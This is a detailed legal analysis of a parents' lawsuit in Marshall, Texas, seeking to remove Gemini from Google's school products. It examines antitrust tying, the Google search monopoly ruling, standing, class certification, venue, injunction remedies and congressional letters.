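Google's market power could support several of the parents' other claims. Texas's deceptive trade practices law forbids companies from taking grossly unfair advantage of consumers, and a company has more opportunity to do so when its customers can't easily leave. If Google argues that schools chose the AI, the parents can reply that schools had little choice. To use market power this way, the parents would have to show only that schools were under real pressure, not that Google violated antitrust law.

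The parents could also add an antitrust claim later, most obviously one for tying, since plaintiffs can usually amend a complaint early in a case.

### What a tying claim requires

Tying means supplying one product only to customers who also take a second one. In a classic case from the 1940s, a large salt producer leased machines to food canners on condition that they also bought its salt. A canner who needed the machine had to take the salt, even if another company's was better or cheaper. Other salt companies had no chance to compete for those sales.

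A plaintiff generally has to establish four things:

| Element | Applied to Google Search in schools | Strength of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate products | The search engine and the AI-written answers | Disputed |
| Power in the market for the first product | Google's power over schools that want a search engine | Strong for the general public, unproven for schools |
| A condition that forces the second product on the buyer | From early 2027, a school that turns on Search has to take AI with it | Strong |
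| An effect on competition | Suppliers of other AI tools lose business | Weak so far |

The claim looks much weaker if the first product is Google Classroom and the second is Gemini, because schools can refuse Gemini and keep Classroom.

The lawyers' phrase "monopoly position in the education space" is a problem because Google's strength in education comes mainly from Classroom and Chromebooks, while the condition applies to Search. The best evidence of Google's power in Search comes from the general public.

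### Whether AI answers are a separate product

In *Jefferson Parish v. Hyde* (1984), a Louisiana hospital had given one firm the exclusive right to provide anaesthesia for its operations. Edwin Hyde, an anaesthetist the hospital had turned away, sued. The hospital argued it sold surgical care as a single package. The Supreme Court disagreed, because patients and surgeons saw anaesthesia as a distinct service and could ask for a particular anaesthetist.

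The Court said that whether two items are separate products depends on "the character of the demand for the two items", not on how closely they work together. It treated surgery and anaesthesia as separate products, even though patients need them together.

This helps the parents answer Google's argument that AI is too deeply integrated into Search to separate. Under *Jefferson Parish*, they could concede that the two work closely together and still point to evidence that people want one without the other. Los Angeles hid AI Overviews while keeping Search, and many people use ChatGPT when they want an AI answer without a list of links.

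But demand from a few school districts may not be enough. The Court asked whether there was enough demand for the second product to make it efficient to offer separately from the first. Google could argue that hardly anyone outside education has asked for Search without AI, and that maintaining a special version for schools would be wasteful.

*United States v. Microsoft* (2001) is closer to Google's situation because it involved software. Microsoft included its browser, Internet Explorer, in Windows and gave computer makers no way to remove it. A trial judge found this illegal tying. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. reversed that finding, partly because it worried that the test from *Jefferson Parish* relies on past demand. Customers can't show much demand for a combined product before somebody makes one, so the first company to combine two programs might lose even if the combination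 was an improvement.

The appeals court told the trial court to weigh the benefits of combining the programs against the harm to competition. The government then dropped the tying claim, so no court ever made that comparison.

A judge who followed *Microsoft* would ask what students gain from having AI inside Search and what competitors lose. Google could argue that a student who doesn't understand a page of results can get an explanation without opening another program. The judge in Marshall has to follow *Jefferson Parish*, because the Supreme Court decided it, but doesn't have to follow the Washington court's approach to software in *Microsoft*.

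However, Microsoft lost another part of the same case. The appeals court agreed that the company had illegally protected its Windows monopoly, partly by mixing the browser's code with Windows code and by leaving the browser off the list of programs that users could remove. Microsoft claimed that integration had benefits but didn't support the claim. The court was more lenient about Windows sometimes overriding a user's choice of browser, because Microsoft gave specific technical reasons and the government didn't rebut them.

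Google might not help its case much by merely stating that Search and AI are "deeply integrated." Its case would be stronger if it showed what stops working when engineers remove the AI answers.

Competitors' practices are also relevant. In *Microsoft*, other companies included browsers with their operating systems, but none made the browser impossible to remove. DuckDuckGo, a much smaller search engine than Google, offers AI-written answers but lets users turn them off. Microsoft replied in 2001 that no other company had integrated a browser and an operating system so thoroughly, and Google could say the same about AI and its search engine.

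A judge could treat some of Google's AI tools differently from others. An AI Overview responds to a search the student has just made, so it looks like a feature of Search. AI Mode does much the same job as the Gemini app, which Google already supplies separately, so the parents would have a better chance of convincing a court that AI Mode is a separate product.

### The ruling that Google has a search monopoly

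In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta of the federal trial court in Washington, D.C. ruled in *United States v. Google* that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general internet search and in the text advertisements that appear with the results. Google handled about 90% of American searches, and about 95% of those on phones. It had paid Apple, phone makers, mobile networks and browser companies to make Google the default search engine, spending more than $26 billion in 2021 alone.

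Having a monopoly isn't illegal. *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper* (Vaheesan, 2026) acknowledges that Google first won the search market by making a better product. Google broke the law by keeping its position through default deals that made it hard for other search engines to reach enough users to compete.

In September 2025 Mehta decided what Google had to do about it. He refused to break up the company but ordered it to share some search data with competitors. He also put limits on how Google distributes Gemini, because he was concerned that Google could use the same tactics to dominate AI:

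- Google can't sign exclusive deals to distribute the Gemini app, Search, its Chrome browser or Google Assistant.
- It can't make a phone maker carry the Gemini app as a condition of licensing other Google apps, such as its app store.
- It can still pay to have its products installed or set as the default, although Mehta later limited default deals to one year.

These terms don't require Google to offer a version of Search without AI. They mainly cover deals with companies that make devices and browsers, and they restrict how Google promotes the Gemini app. Schools will be able to refuse that app and keep Search. Google's plan for schools therefore doesn't obviously violate the order.

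Vaheesan thinks the remedies are far too weak for the offence, and says that Mehta and a second judge, who ruled against Google over advertising technology, left the company's "competitive weapons" intact. Vaheesan works for the Open Markets Institute, which filed briefs supporting the government in both cases.

Both sides have appealed to the court that decided *Microsoft*. Google wants it to throw out the monopoly ruling, arguing that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws", according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). The government wants the court to uphold the ruling but bar Google from sharing its search advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026).

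The states that joined the government's case want Google banned from paying for default placement on phones. Without a ban, they say, Google will be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", as quoted in Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*.

Google and the Justice Department jointly asked the appeals court to prioritize the case so that it could hear arguments as early as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. The two sides are still arguing in Mehta's court over how to carry out the existing order. Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* reports that Google has accused the government of demanding more than Mehta intended.

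If the ruling survives the appeal, the parents might not have to prove a monopoly from scratch, which usually takes years and expensive economists. Federal law lets private plaintiffs use a final judgment that the government has won in an antitrust case as initial evidence against the same company, which the company then has to rebut. If the appeals court overturns the ruling, the parents would have to prove Google's power themselves.

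### Why power over the public may not be power over schools

Mehta's ruling relied heavily on the fact that most ordinary people use whatever search engine comes with a new phone, so companies will pay billions to be the default. A school district, by contrast, employs someone to choose settings for thousands of devices at once. If most districts could change their search engine as quickly as Los Angeles says it could, Google would have little power to make them accept AI.

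In *Jefferson Parish*, the hospital won because it had too little power over patients. Some patients would have found it inconvenient to go elsewhere, but 70% of those living in the area already did. Google's share of searches is much larger than the hospital's share of patients was, but the case shows that a court will consider customers' ability to switch as well as their preferences.

The parents could argue that schools depend so heavily on Google's other products that dropping any of them is difficult. In *Eastman Kodak v. Image Technical Services* (1992), the Supreme Court accepted that Kodak might have power over customers who had already bought its expensive copiers, even if it faced plenty of competition for new ones. Schools have likewise bought Chromebooks and built lessons around Classroom. But Chromebooks work with other search engines, so this dependence better explains why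 schools keep Google's laptops and software than why they would have to accept Google Search.

Parents in an earlier privacy suit alleged that almost 70% of American schools use Google Workspace for Education, according to Government Technology's *California Parents Sue Google, Alleging It Tracks Students*. That figure is evidence of Google's strong position in school software, but not of power over schools' choice of search engine.

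Better evidence should be available in 2027. If many districts leave Search off and teach much as before, it will be hard to argue that they need it. If districts that object to AI turn Search back on within weeks because lessons and research projects have stalled, the parents' claim of coercion will look much stronger.

### When schools don't want any AI

Herbert Hovenkamp, a law professor and one of the leading American authorities on antitrust, raises the most serious objection to a tying claim in *Will Antitrust Law Force Google to Provide Search Without AI?* (2026). He argues that tying law protects buyers who want to get the second product from another seller, but not buyers who don't want it at all.

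Hovenkamp compares the schools to someone who asks a bakery to take the nuts off its brownies. The customer doesn't plan to buy nuts from another shop, so no other seller of nuts loses a sale. Courts have taken the same view of cable companies, so a subscriber who wants 10 channels can't use tying law to escape a package of 230. The Supreme Court said in *Jefferson Parish* that forcing a buyer to take something he wouldn't have bought from anyone doesn't shut out other sellers.

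If every objecting school wanted no generative AI at all, Hovenkamp's argument would be nearly decisive. A district could have good educational reasons for objecting and still have no tying claim.

But some districts do want another company's AI, as New York City's choice of tools for its high schools shows. Hovenkamp accepts that, in the right conditions, a school might have a claim if it wanted to replace Google's AI with another company's.

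Suppose a district pays for an AI maths tutor that gives hints, and also turns on Google Search. Students soon find that AI Mode will solve the problems for them. They stop using the tutor, and the district cancels its subscription. The tutor's maker has lost a customer partly because Google put its own AI in front of the same students. If this happened in enough districts, it could reduce competition in educational AI.

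Nobody has yet shown that Google uses its market power to force AI on schools. Google's plan doesn't forbid a district from using other AI tools alongside Search, and the company that makes the tutor might have lost its customer for other reasons, such as price or poor results. That company would also be a more natural plaintiff than the parents, because it would be losing business.

Penske Media, whose titles include *Rolling Stone*, *Variety* and *The Hollywood Reporter*, has already brought an antitrust suit over Google's AI answers. In its complaint, Penske Media (2025) accuses Google of using its "adjudicated monopoly" in search to make publishers supply material for those answers. It says publishers can't refuse without damaging their position in Search. Publishers do business with Google and compete with its summaries for readers, so they can describe a commercial injury much more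 easily than a parent can.

Another possible theory is closer to the part of the case that Microsoft lost. Chatbots such as ChatGPT threaten Google Search because people can ask them questions they would once have typed into a search engine. A plaintiff could argue that Google is adding AI to Search, and refusing to let schools remove it, to protect its search monopoly from them. The plaintiff would then not have to prove that AI answers are a separate product. However, Google would reply that improving Search in response to ChatGPT is how competition should work, and courts are wary of punishing companies for redesigning their products.

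### Other difficulties for the parents

Google includes basic Gemini features in Workspace for Education at no charge and sells more advanced ones as add-ons, according to eMarketer's *Gemini goes to school*. Schools forced to take the free features therefore haven't been overcharged for them. This doesn't rule out an antitrust claim, because Judge Mehta treated search as a market even though the public pays nothing for it, and Microsoft faced an antitrust case over Internet Explorer even though it didn't charge extra for it. But the parents would have to show a harm other than a higher price, such as schools getting a worse search engine than they would if Google had to compete for them.

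**The customers are schools.** Google could argue that only schools can complain about the terms on which they get Search, an argument similar to the one it made about school consent in *Schwarz v. Google*. Parents can seek an injunction under antitrust law without having bought anything from Google, but they must show that a loss of competition threatens to harm them. If a child learns less because AI Mode does the homework, that harm doesn't obviously come from a loss of competition.

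The parents might answer that other search engines would compete to offer schools an AI-free product if Google hadn't kept them small. That may be true, but DuckDuckGo already lets users turn its AI off, so Google can ask why schools don't use it.

The existence of other search engines matters more for schools because a district can move all its students at once. It isn't a complete defence for Google, since Judge Mehta found that the company had a monopoly even though Bing and DuckDuckGo were available. How much work switching takes in practice, including filtering and privacy checks, would be a central question for both sides' experts.

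The policy central to the coercion claim starts in January 2027, so it had not taken effect when the parents sued. They don't have to wait, because a court can act against a threatened antitrust violation. But Google could change the plan first, as it did when it announced in November that it would reverse the default it had introduced in August. Until the new policy begins, schools get Search with AI whether or not they ask for it, which is arguably a cruder version of the same tie.

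### Lina Khan's criticism

On the day Google announced its plan, Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, wrote on social media that "Google is using its search monopoly to coerce schools into adopting AI," Ortutay reported. She said this showed the danger of letting an unregulated monopolist control an essential service, and that Google was making clear it would punish schools that didn't comply.

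Khan's statement fairly describes how the plan looks to a district that relies on Search and doesn't want AI. She has good grounds for calling Search a monopoly, at least while Mehta's ruling stands. "Unregulated" is less accurate, since Google is under a court order about Search, though the order doesn't cover this problem. In saying "coerce", she assumes that schools can't reasonably switch to another provider, which nobody has proved. She also didn't say which law Google had broken.

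In Phillips's announcement of the plan, Google responded that schools should have control over AI in their classrooms and that the new settings help administrators manage it. That answers Khan on the Gemini tools but not on Search, which she was criticising.

### Winning customers while they are young

The parents' lawyers say Google went into schools to make children "lifelong Google customers". Some of Google's documents support this. Plaintiffs in the social media lawsuits against Google, Meta and other companies filed the documents, heavily redacted, in a California federal court in January 2026.

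*Chromebooks train schoolkids to be loyal customers, internal Google document suggests* (Roth, 2026) describes a November 2020 presentation that discussed investing in schools to "onboard kids" into Google's products, and stated that this "leads to brand trust and loyalty over their lifetime". The presentation included a study of how the laptop brands that schools use affect what people buy later. NBC News' *Google's work in schools aims to create a 'pipeline of future users'* quotes other slides in its title. Those slides described how Google's growing presence in schools helped to build this pipeline.

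Roth's report shows that the most quoted line from the documents, "You get that loyalty early, and potentially for life," comes from a 2017 New York Times article about technology companies competing for students. Google's staff copied it into the presentation and used it several times, so they evidently thought it important. *Google's work in schools aims to create a 'pipeline of future users'* (Greenhalgh, 2026), a researcher's blog post, called the NBC story an example of "saying the quiet part out loud". But the loyalty line is weaker evidence than a sentence that Google's executives wrote themselves, and the line about brand trust is a better one for the parents to cite.

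An undated set of slides described imagined scenarios in which parents asked their children why they weren't watching more YouTube, and school administrators moved money from textbooks to YouTube subscriptions. It's unclear how seriously anyone took these scenarios. Google didn't answer NBC's questions about who the documents were for.

Google's spokesperson Jack Malon said that the documents "mischaracterize our work". He said that Google doesn't market YouTube directly to schools and that it was responding to teachers' demand for good material. He also said that schools must get parents' consent before students under 18 can use YouTube, but none of these points explains the slides about Chromebooks and brand loyalty.

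The documents are good evidence that people at Google saw schools as a source of future customers, but not that Google did anything illegal to win them. Apple gave schools discounts on its computers in the 1990s, and MATR's *A.I. Companies are trying to capture the brains of American's students* (2026), a repost of a New York Times article, describes Apple, Google and Microsoft as having competed for years for classrooms and long-term customers. Google could use that history in its defence, because companies that have to compete for customers may not have a monopoly.

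In an antitrust case, a judge would use such documents mainly to help interpret how Google's conduct was likely to affect competition. The parents might find them more useful for answering Google's claim that it designs its school products around learning. Kathryn Kurtz, YouTube's head of youth and learning, testified in 2025 that the company had not measured whether YouTube improved students' learning and had no data showing that it raised their grades or test scores. But her testimony was about YouTube, and the presentation on brand loyalty dates from three years before Google released Gemini. The parents' lawyers would need to find out what Google's executives wrote in 2026, when they decided to turn Gemini on for schoolchildren.

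## Asking for a court order instead of money

According to Faisal, the parents are mainly asking for a court order that would end all use of Gemini in Google's "Suite of Education Products". That suite includes Chromebooks, the Chrome browser, Google Search and the classroom software, which by the parents' count about 35 million American children use for school. The request therefore seems to cover the AI answers in Search as well as the chatbot. The parents also list weaker orders in case the judge refuses, but their lawyers clearly want removal. "Google's AI has no business in schools," said Julie Liddell, the founder of EdTech Law Center, in Tech Justice Law's announcement.

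Because the parents want a court order instead of money, they don't have to prove how much Gemini has harmed each family. They must still show that it poses a real threat of future injury to their children. They could also lose on procedural grounds before a judge decides whether Gemini is harmful.

### What the parents gain and give up

A suit for damages on behalf of millions of families would be very hard to run as a class action. The court would have to determine, for example, how much Gemini contributed to a child's year of weaker algebra and how much money that loss was worth. Because the answers would differ for every child, a judge would probably refuse to certify the class. A request for one order against Google avoids these calculations.

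By asking for a court order instead of money, the parents probably give up a jury trial. The Constitution guarantees one in most federal suits for money, but a judge alone normally decides whether to grant an injunction. McKool Smith's record of large jury verdicts is therefore less useful here.

A suit that can't end in a large payment also puts less financial pressure on Google. *Designing Technology Remedies*, a framework for lawyers and judges by Chapman, Cooper and colleagues (2026), recommends combining damages with orders to change a company's conduct. Meetali Jain of Tech Justice Law is one of its eight authors. The framework reviews nearly 100 earlier remedies and concludes from litigation over tobacco, medicines and e-cigarettes that damages alone had not changed entrenched business practices. The Marshall suit relies on court orders alone, though suits over injuries to particular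 children, such as *Emma v. Google*, could supply some of the financial pressure.

Other families could probably still sue for compensation later, since courts generally don't bar class members from seeking damages after a class action for an injunction. The eight named parents take more of a risk, because someone who could have asked for money in one suit often can't seek it in another.

### Marshall or California

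Google loses any objection to the court's power over it unless it raises that objection in its first response. Google supplies schools in the Eastern District of Texas, so the Texas family can probably sue there, especially if the children go to school in that district.

The seven families from other states have a bigger problem, because the Texas court may not have power over Google for their claims. In *Bristol-Myers Squibb v. Superior Court* (2017), hundreds of people from other states joined Californians in suing a drug company in California. The Supreme Court ruled that California's courts had no power over the company for the non-Californians' claims, because none of the events behind those claims had happened in California. Google is headquartered in California and incorporated in Delaware, so it could argue that a court in Texas can't rule on what its software did to a child in Indiana.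 The Supreme Court left open whether the same limit applies in federal courts, but many federal judges have applied it to named plaintiffs.

Google could also ask the judge to move the whole case to the federal court in northern California, which could hear all eight families' claims. The Fifth Circuit, the appeals court that covers Texas, would require Google to show that the other court is clearly more convenient for the parties and witnesses. In *In re Volkswagen* (2008), the Fifth Circuit made the Marshall court transfer a suit over a car crash in Dallas. In *In re TikTok* (2023), it sent a software dispute from Texas to northern California, where important witnesses worked. But in *In re Clarke* (2024), it undid a transfer and said that the gain in convenience must be significant and plainly likely to happen.

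Google would have a good argument for a transfer under these rulings, and it will probably get one if it asks. Many of the people who design its school products presumably work in California, and *Schwarz* and *Emma* both reached federal court there. Marshall isn't convenient for most of the families either.

Google may decide not to ask for a transfer to California. A judge there would follow that region's appeals court on questions of federal law, so Google would lose the benefit of Fifth Circuit rulings on free speech, Section 230 and uninjured users. The parents also have reasons to stay in Marshall. The court's local rules don't let a company withhold documents just because it has asked for a dismissal or a transfer, so the parents' lawyers could start reading Google's internal records within months.

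### Whether the children face a future injury

A plaintiff needs standing to seek an injunction, and a past injury alone isn't enough. The leading case is *Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983). Police officers stopped Adolph Lyons over a broken tail light and choked him until he lost consciousness. He sued for damages and for an order restricting chokeholds. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that he couldn't seek the order, because he hadn't shown that the police were likely to choke him again. He could still pursue his claim for damages, but the parents suing Google have no such claim.

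Lyons might never have met another violent officer, but a student who uses Google Search at school will see AI Overviews again this week. That difference helps the parents, but seeing an AI Overview about volcanoes, for example, isn't obviously an injury.

In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court held that plaintiffs must have suffered a concrete harm to recover damages. A credit bureau had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. The Court let 1,853 of them recover damages because the bureau had sent their misleading reports to businesses. The other 6,332 could not, because the errors in their files had not concretely harmed them. The Court added that a risk of future harm can support an injunction if the harm is "sufficiently imminent and substantial". A family that seeks an injunction instead of money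 can therefore sue over such a danger before it has hurt anyone.

The parents can describe the danger in several ways, and the most certain injuries are the hardest to call concrete:

| Injury | How likely it is to happen to these children | Whether a court would count it |
|---|---|---|
| AI encourages a child to self-harm | Unknown, probably rare | Certainly |
| A child learns less by copying answers | Plausible, varies by child | Doubtful, since courts have been reluctant to treat lost learning as an injury |
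| Google saves a child's searches without a parent's agreement | Near certain where the setting is on | Possibly, by analogy with older privacy claims |
| Parents lose their say over the child's use of AI | Near certain where the AI is on | Disputed |

The Fifth Circuit has accepted an injury like the one in the last row. In *Deanda v. Becerra* (2024), a Texas father objected to a federal programme that gave teenagers contraception without asking their parents. The court let him sue although none of his daughters had used the programme, because the programme took away his right under Texas law to consent to their medical care. The Google parents would need to identify a similar right over school software, which is much less well established. *Deanda* is probably their best answer to *Lyons*, but it would no longer bind the judge if the case moved to California.

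A lot will depend on which Gemini features are switched on in each child's account. If a district turned off the Gemini tab in September, its students face no immediate threat from the tab, even if it is dangerous elsewhere. The news reports don't give these settings for the 11 children, but Google's lawyers will surely look them up.

### Challenging a policy that hasn't started

Courts don't rule on disputes that depend on events that may never happen. Lawyers call this rule ripeness, and Google could use it against any challenge to its plan for Search in 2027.

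Students already get AI answers in Search that schools can't turn off, so the parents can challenge those now. Their objection to the new plan is less certain, because nobody knows yet whether each family's district will turn Search back on, and the AI with it. Google could also change the details before the launch.

The objection that the claim is not ripe should soon weaken, because a judge assesses ripeness when ruling, not when the plaintiffs filed, and the new policy will probably have begun by then. The parents can ask to add the new facts to their complaint.

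The plan creates a more lasting problem for the complaint about August, because once Google turns the Gemini tab off by default, it can argue that the judge has nothing left to correct. A defendant can't usually end a case by stopping what it was doing, since it could start again once the case was over. Google would have to make it clear that it won't. It can point out that it announced the change before the parents sued, so it wasn't trying to escape this lawsuit. But it reversed its policy in under three months, which suggests how easily it could do so again.

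A small claim for money would have offered some protection here. In *Uzuegbunam v. Preczewski* (2021), a Georgia college dropped its restrictions on speech after a student sued. The Supreme Court let the case continue because he had asked for nominal damages, which can be as little as a dollar. The parents could still amend their complaint to add such a claim, although it might complicate their class action.

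### One class and three families

Class certification has become more important since *Trump v. CASA* (2025), in which the Supreme Court held that federal judges probably can't issue orders protecting everyone when only a few people have sued. That case concerned a presidential order on citizenship, but the Court relied on the general powers of federal judges. If the judge in Marshall refuses to certify a class, the parents might win and get an order covering only 11 school accounts.

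The parents will presumably rely on Rule 23(b)(2) of the federal court rules, which allows a class action for an injunction when the defendant has acted on grounds that "apply generally to the class". In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the Supreme Court read this to mean that a single order must provide relief to every member. About 1.5 million women had accused Wal-Mart of discrimination in pay and promotion. The Court rejected the class, partly because the company had left those decisions to thousands of local managers and the women hadn't shown a common cause. It also ruled unanimously that their claims for back pay didn't belong in this kind of class. The Google parents avoid the problem with back pay because they aren't asking for money.

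Google will probably compare school administrators to Wal-Mart's managers. The comparison fits the Gemini tab fairly well, because each district can turn it off, but it fits Search badly, because Google made one decision for every school.

Consider three families in the proposed class. One lives in a district that has banned Gemini but still uses Google Search. Another lives in a district that offers Gemini only to students whose parents have signed a form, and these parents signed. The last has a son who uses Gemini in a district that offers it freely, and his parents want him to keep it. The possible orders would affect them differently:

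| Order | Family whose district bans Gemini | Family that signed a form | Family that wants Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove Gemini from all school products | AI answers disappear from Search, otherwise no change | Loses a tool it agreed to | Loses a tool it wants |
| Gemini off until the district turns it on | No change | No change once the district turns it on | Keeps it if the district turns it on |
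| An off switch for the AI in Search | District can remove the AI answers | District can choose | District can choose |
| AI off until each parent agrees | No AI answers unless the parents agree | Little change | Keeps it by signing a form |

Only an order removing Gemini would put these families in conflict. The other orders would give all three roughly what they want, provided their districts cooperate. But those orders would do less for a parent who thinks the AI is too dangerous for any child to use at school.

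The lawyers could leave out families that want Gemini by defining the class as parents who object, but judges dislike definitions that depend on what people think, because nobody can tell from a record who belongs. Redefining the class also wouldn't help the boy who uses Gemini. If Google removed it from his school, he would lose it whether or not he was a member. If he is a member, he has no right to leave, because Rule 23(b)(2) doesn't require the court to let people opt out, or even to notify them at the start.

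The Fifth Circuit faced a similar problem in *M.D. v. Perry* (2012), when it overturned the certification of a class of Texas foster children because their claims and the orders they wanted were too varied. The children's lawyers came back with narrower groups, and in 2018 the court upheld parts of an injunction. The parents suing Google could similarly propose a separate class for each product. The most promising class would be students who get AI answers in Search because their schools have no setting to turn them off.

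### Whether school districts must take part

The parents have sued Google but not the school districts, although a court order would change what the districts can use. The court rules require a judge to consider whether an absent party's interests are so closely involved that it should join the case. A district that has trained its teachers to use Gemini and built lessons around it has a good argument that it should join.

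There are about 13,000 school districts, so adding them all to the suit isn't practical. The parents can also cite *Temple v. Synthes* (1990), in which a patient sued the maker of a broken implant in federal court and pursued the surgeon and the hospital separately under Louisiana law. The Supreme Court held that the patient didn't have to bring everyone who might share the blame into the federal suit. The judge in Marshall probably won't dismiss the case over the districts' absence.

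Districts can ask to join the lawsuit, or send the judge written arguments without joining. The judge would be sensible to invite both Los Angeles and a district that is happy with Gemini. In their complaint, as quoted by Claims Journal, the parents accuse Google of "abusing the trust of school districts", and the districts could tell the judge whether they agree.

### The test for an injunction

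If the parents overcame all this and proved that Google had broken the law, they still wouldn't be entitled to an injunction automatically. *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006) was a dispute over a patent that covered eBay's "Buy It Now" feature. The Supreme Court rejected the idea that a patent holder who wins should nearly always get an order stopping the infringement. A plaintiff must show four things:

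- **An injury that nobody can repair.** The parents say that Google is "irreparably damaging" young people's education and well-being, according to ABC News. Their choice of adverb matches the legal test. A child can't repeat third grade with a different search engine, so this is a strong point if they can prove the damage.
- **That money wouldn't be enough.** The difficulty of pricing a lost year of learning helps them here, although it would have hurt them in a suit for damages.
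- **That the balance of hardship favours an order.** An off switch would cost Google some engineering. Removal would cost it a large part of its school business in AI, and schools would have to replace the tools they use.
- **That the order wouldn't harm the public interest.** A judge would have to consider students who benefit from Gemini, as well as the fact that elected school boards have chosen to use it.

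Judges are also supposed to burden a defendant no more than necessary to protect the plaintiffs. This is probably the biggest obstacle to removal. If the danger comes from AI that schools can't refuse, giving schools a switch to control it would remove the danger without affecting schools that want to use it. To get Gemini out of every school, the parents would have to prove that it is unsafe even where a district has studied it, turned it on and supervised its use.

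An injunction also has to describe in reasonable detail what the defendant must do. "Eliminate Gemini" is vague because Google can change which products carry the name. It has already added "Gemini" to NotebookLM's name, and it could remove the word from other products. It would be better for a judge to describe the function, for example by prohibiting AI-written responses to students' searches.

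### Which order would do the most

The parents' main request, to remove a whole product from schools, goes further than the measures Chapman and colleagues recommend. The parents' weaker requests fit that advice better. The framework recommends banning the particular design features that cause the harm in a case, such as chatbot replies that manipulate a user's emotions to prolong a conversation. Where a ban for every user isn't appropriate, it recommends safer default settings, which for children would include a chatbot that doesn't imitate a human.

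**Off by default.** Chapman and colleagues cite research showing that most people keep a feature that is already on and rarely turn on one that is off. The research covered individual users, and school administrators should be more attentive, but the August change surprised some of them too. Google already plans to turn Gemini off by default in 2027, so an order requiring this would mainly stop Google from reversing that plan.

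An order requiring Google to offer search without AI would change the most for schools, because Google has no such option. Common Sense Media has advised students to stop using Google's AI search until schools can disable the AI, according to The Next Web. A judge could specify the result, a page of links with no AI-written text on school accounts, and let Google's engineers decide how to produce it. Google would then have to prove its claim about integration, since a judge is unlikely to order something impossible. But a district could still leave the AI on, which would not help a parent who objected.

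Only an order requiring **each parent's consent** would give parents the decision. It fits poorly with the framework, which rejects remedies that rely mainly on users' consent. Chapman and colleagues warn of "consent fatigue", in which people see so many requests that they stop reading them. But they are mostly discussing websites that ask users about their data, so the warning applies less to one form a year about a chatbot. They also approve of an order against Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, that kept children's personal information private unless a parent or the user agreed to share it.

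In practice, Google doesn't know who a student's parents are but schools do, so schools would have to collect the forms, chase the missing ones and plan lessons for classes in which some children have Gemini and others don't. Google would also repeat the argument that MLex reported it made in *Schwarz*, that a school's consent is enough.

An order to remove Gemini from schools entirely would be the easiest to check, and it would protect children whose parents never read a form. It would also take the most away from people who have no complaint.

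Whichever order a judge chose, someone would have to make sure it worked. Chapman and colleagues recommend an independent monitor with the power to audit the company. They also recommend experiments in which the company withholds a feature from a random group of users and compares them with the rest. Google could run such an experiment with AI Overview in a few hundred schools. The results would help settle the arguments about both learning and safety.

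Many of the framework's examples come from settlements, so they are limited evidence of what a court would order. A company can agree to a monitor or a redesign that a judge might hesitate to impose. Settlements can also leave important decisions unmade. Meta has settled with a group of states and accepted binding protections for young people on Facebook and Instagram, but key choices about how to carry them out and judge their success are still to come, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Litigating Technology Design*. The institute, which also worked on the framework, has published nine recommendations for overseeing that settlement.

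### What happens next

News reports of the suit mention no date for a hearing or a trial. The general rules for federal courts give a rough timetable:

| Step | Timing |
|---|---|
| Formal delivery of the complaint to Google and Alphabet | By 1 March 2027, unless the judge allows longer |
| Formal delivery to DeepMind in Britain | No fixed deadline |
| Google's first response | 21 days after delivery, so 22 December at the earliest, or 60 days after the parents' request if Google waives formal delivery |
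| The judge's schedule for the case | Usually within about three months of delivery |
| Decision on the class | "At an early practicable time", which often means a year or more |
| Request to appeal the decision on the class | Within 14 days of it |

Companies often waive formal delivery of a lawsuit to get more time to respond. If Google does, its response will be due around the end of January or later, and by then its new settings for schools may already be in force. The court could then take months to rule on a request to dismiss the case.

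The parents could seek a faster result by asking for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that lasts until the trial. They would have to show that they are likely to win and that their children are likely to suffer irreparable harm in the meantime. The news reports don't mention such a request. Making one would require the parents to produce evidence about their own children within weeks, and a refusal would be an early sign that the judge finds the case weak. If they don't ask, Google will probably question why they can wait for a trial when they say the danger to their children is so serious. Without a temporary order, students will almost certainly finish this school year under whatever settings Google and their districts choose.

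## Lawmakers' calls to investigate Google

Between October and December 2026, current and incoming members of Congress sent Google at least four letters about AI in schools. On 1 December, the day the parents sued, nearly 40 members also asked the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to investigate the company. Neither agency has announced an investigation. Google has no legal duty to answer the letters, but Democrats could use subpoenas to force it to answer after they take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027.

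### Letters, requests and investigations

Journalists use words such as "probe" and "inquiry" loosely. For example, Keith (2026), in *Hawley, Blumenthal Press Google on AI Risks in Schools*, introduces two senators' questions to Google as "a bipartisan inquiry". Lawmakers have three main ways to pursue a company, and they differ in whether it has to cooperate:

- Any member of Congress can write to a company and ask questions. The company can ignore them, though it may not want to look evasive.
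- Members can ask a federal agency to investigate. The agency decides whether to do so and doesn't have to explain its decision.
- An agency or a congressional committee can open its own investigation and issue subpoenas, which are legal orders to hand over documents or testify. A company that refuses may end up in court.

| Date | Who acted | What they did | Whether Google had to respond |
|---|---|---|---|
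| September 2025 | A Senate subcommittee led by Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican | Asked Google and other companies for records as part of an investigation of chatbots | Not without a subpoena, which the subcommittee could seek |
| 4 June 2026 | Three senators from both parties | Asked Congress's auditor to study AI in schools | No |
| 21 October 2026 | Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat | Sent Google nine questions | No |
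| 9 November 2026 | Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat | Asked Google to reverse its Search policy | No |
| 1 December 2026 | Nearly 40 members of Congress | Asked the Justice Department and the FTC to investigate | Only if an agency opens an investigation and demands records |
| 1 December 2026 | Three of those members | Sent Google demands and questions | No |

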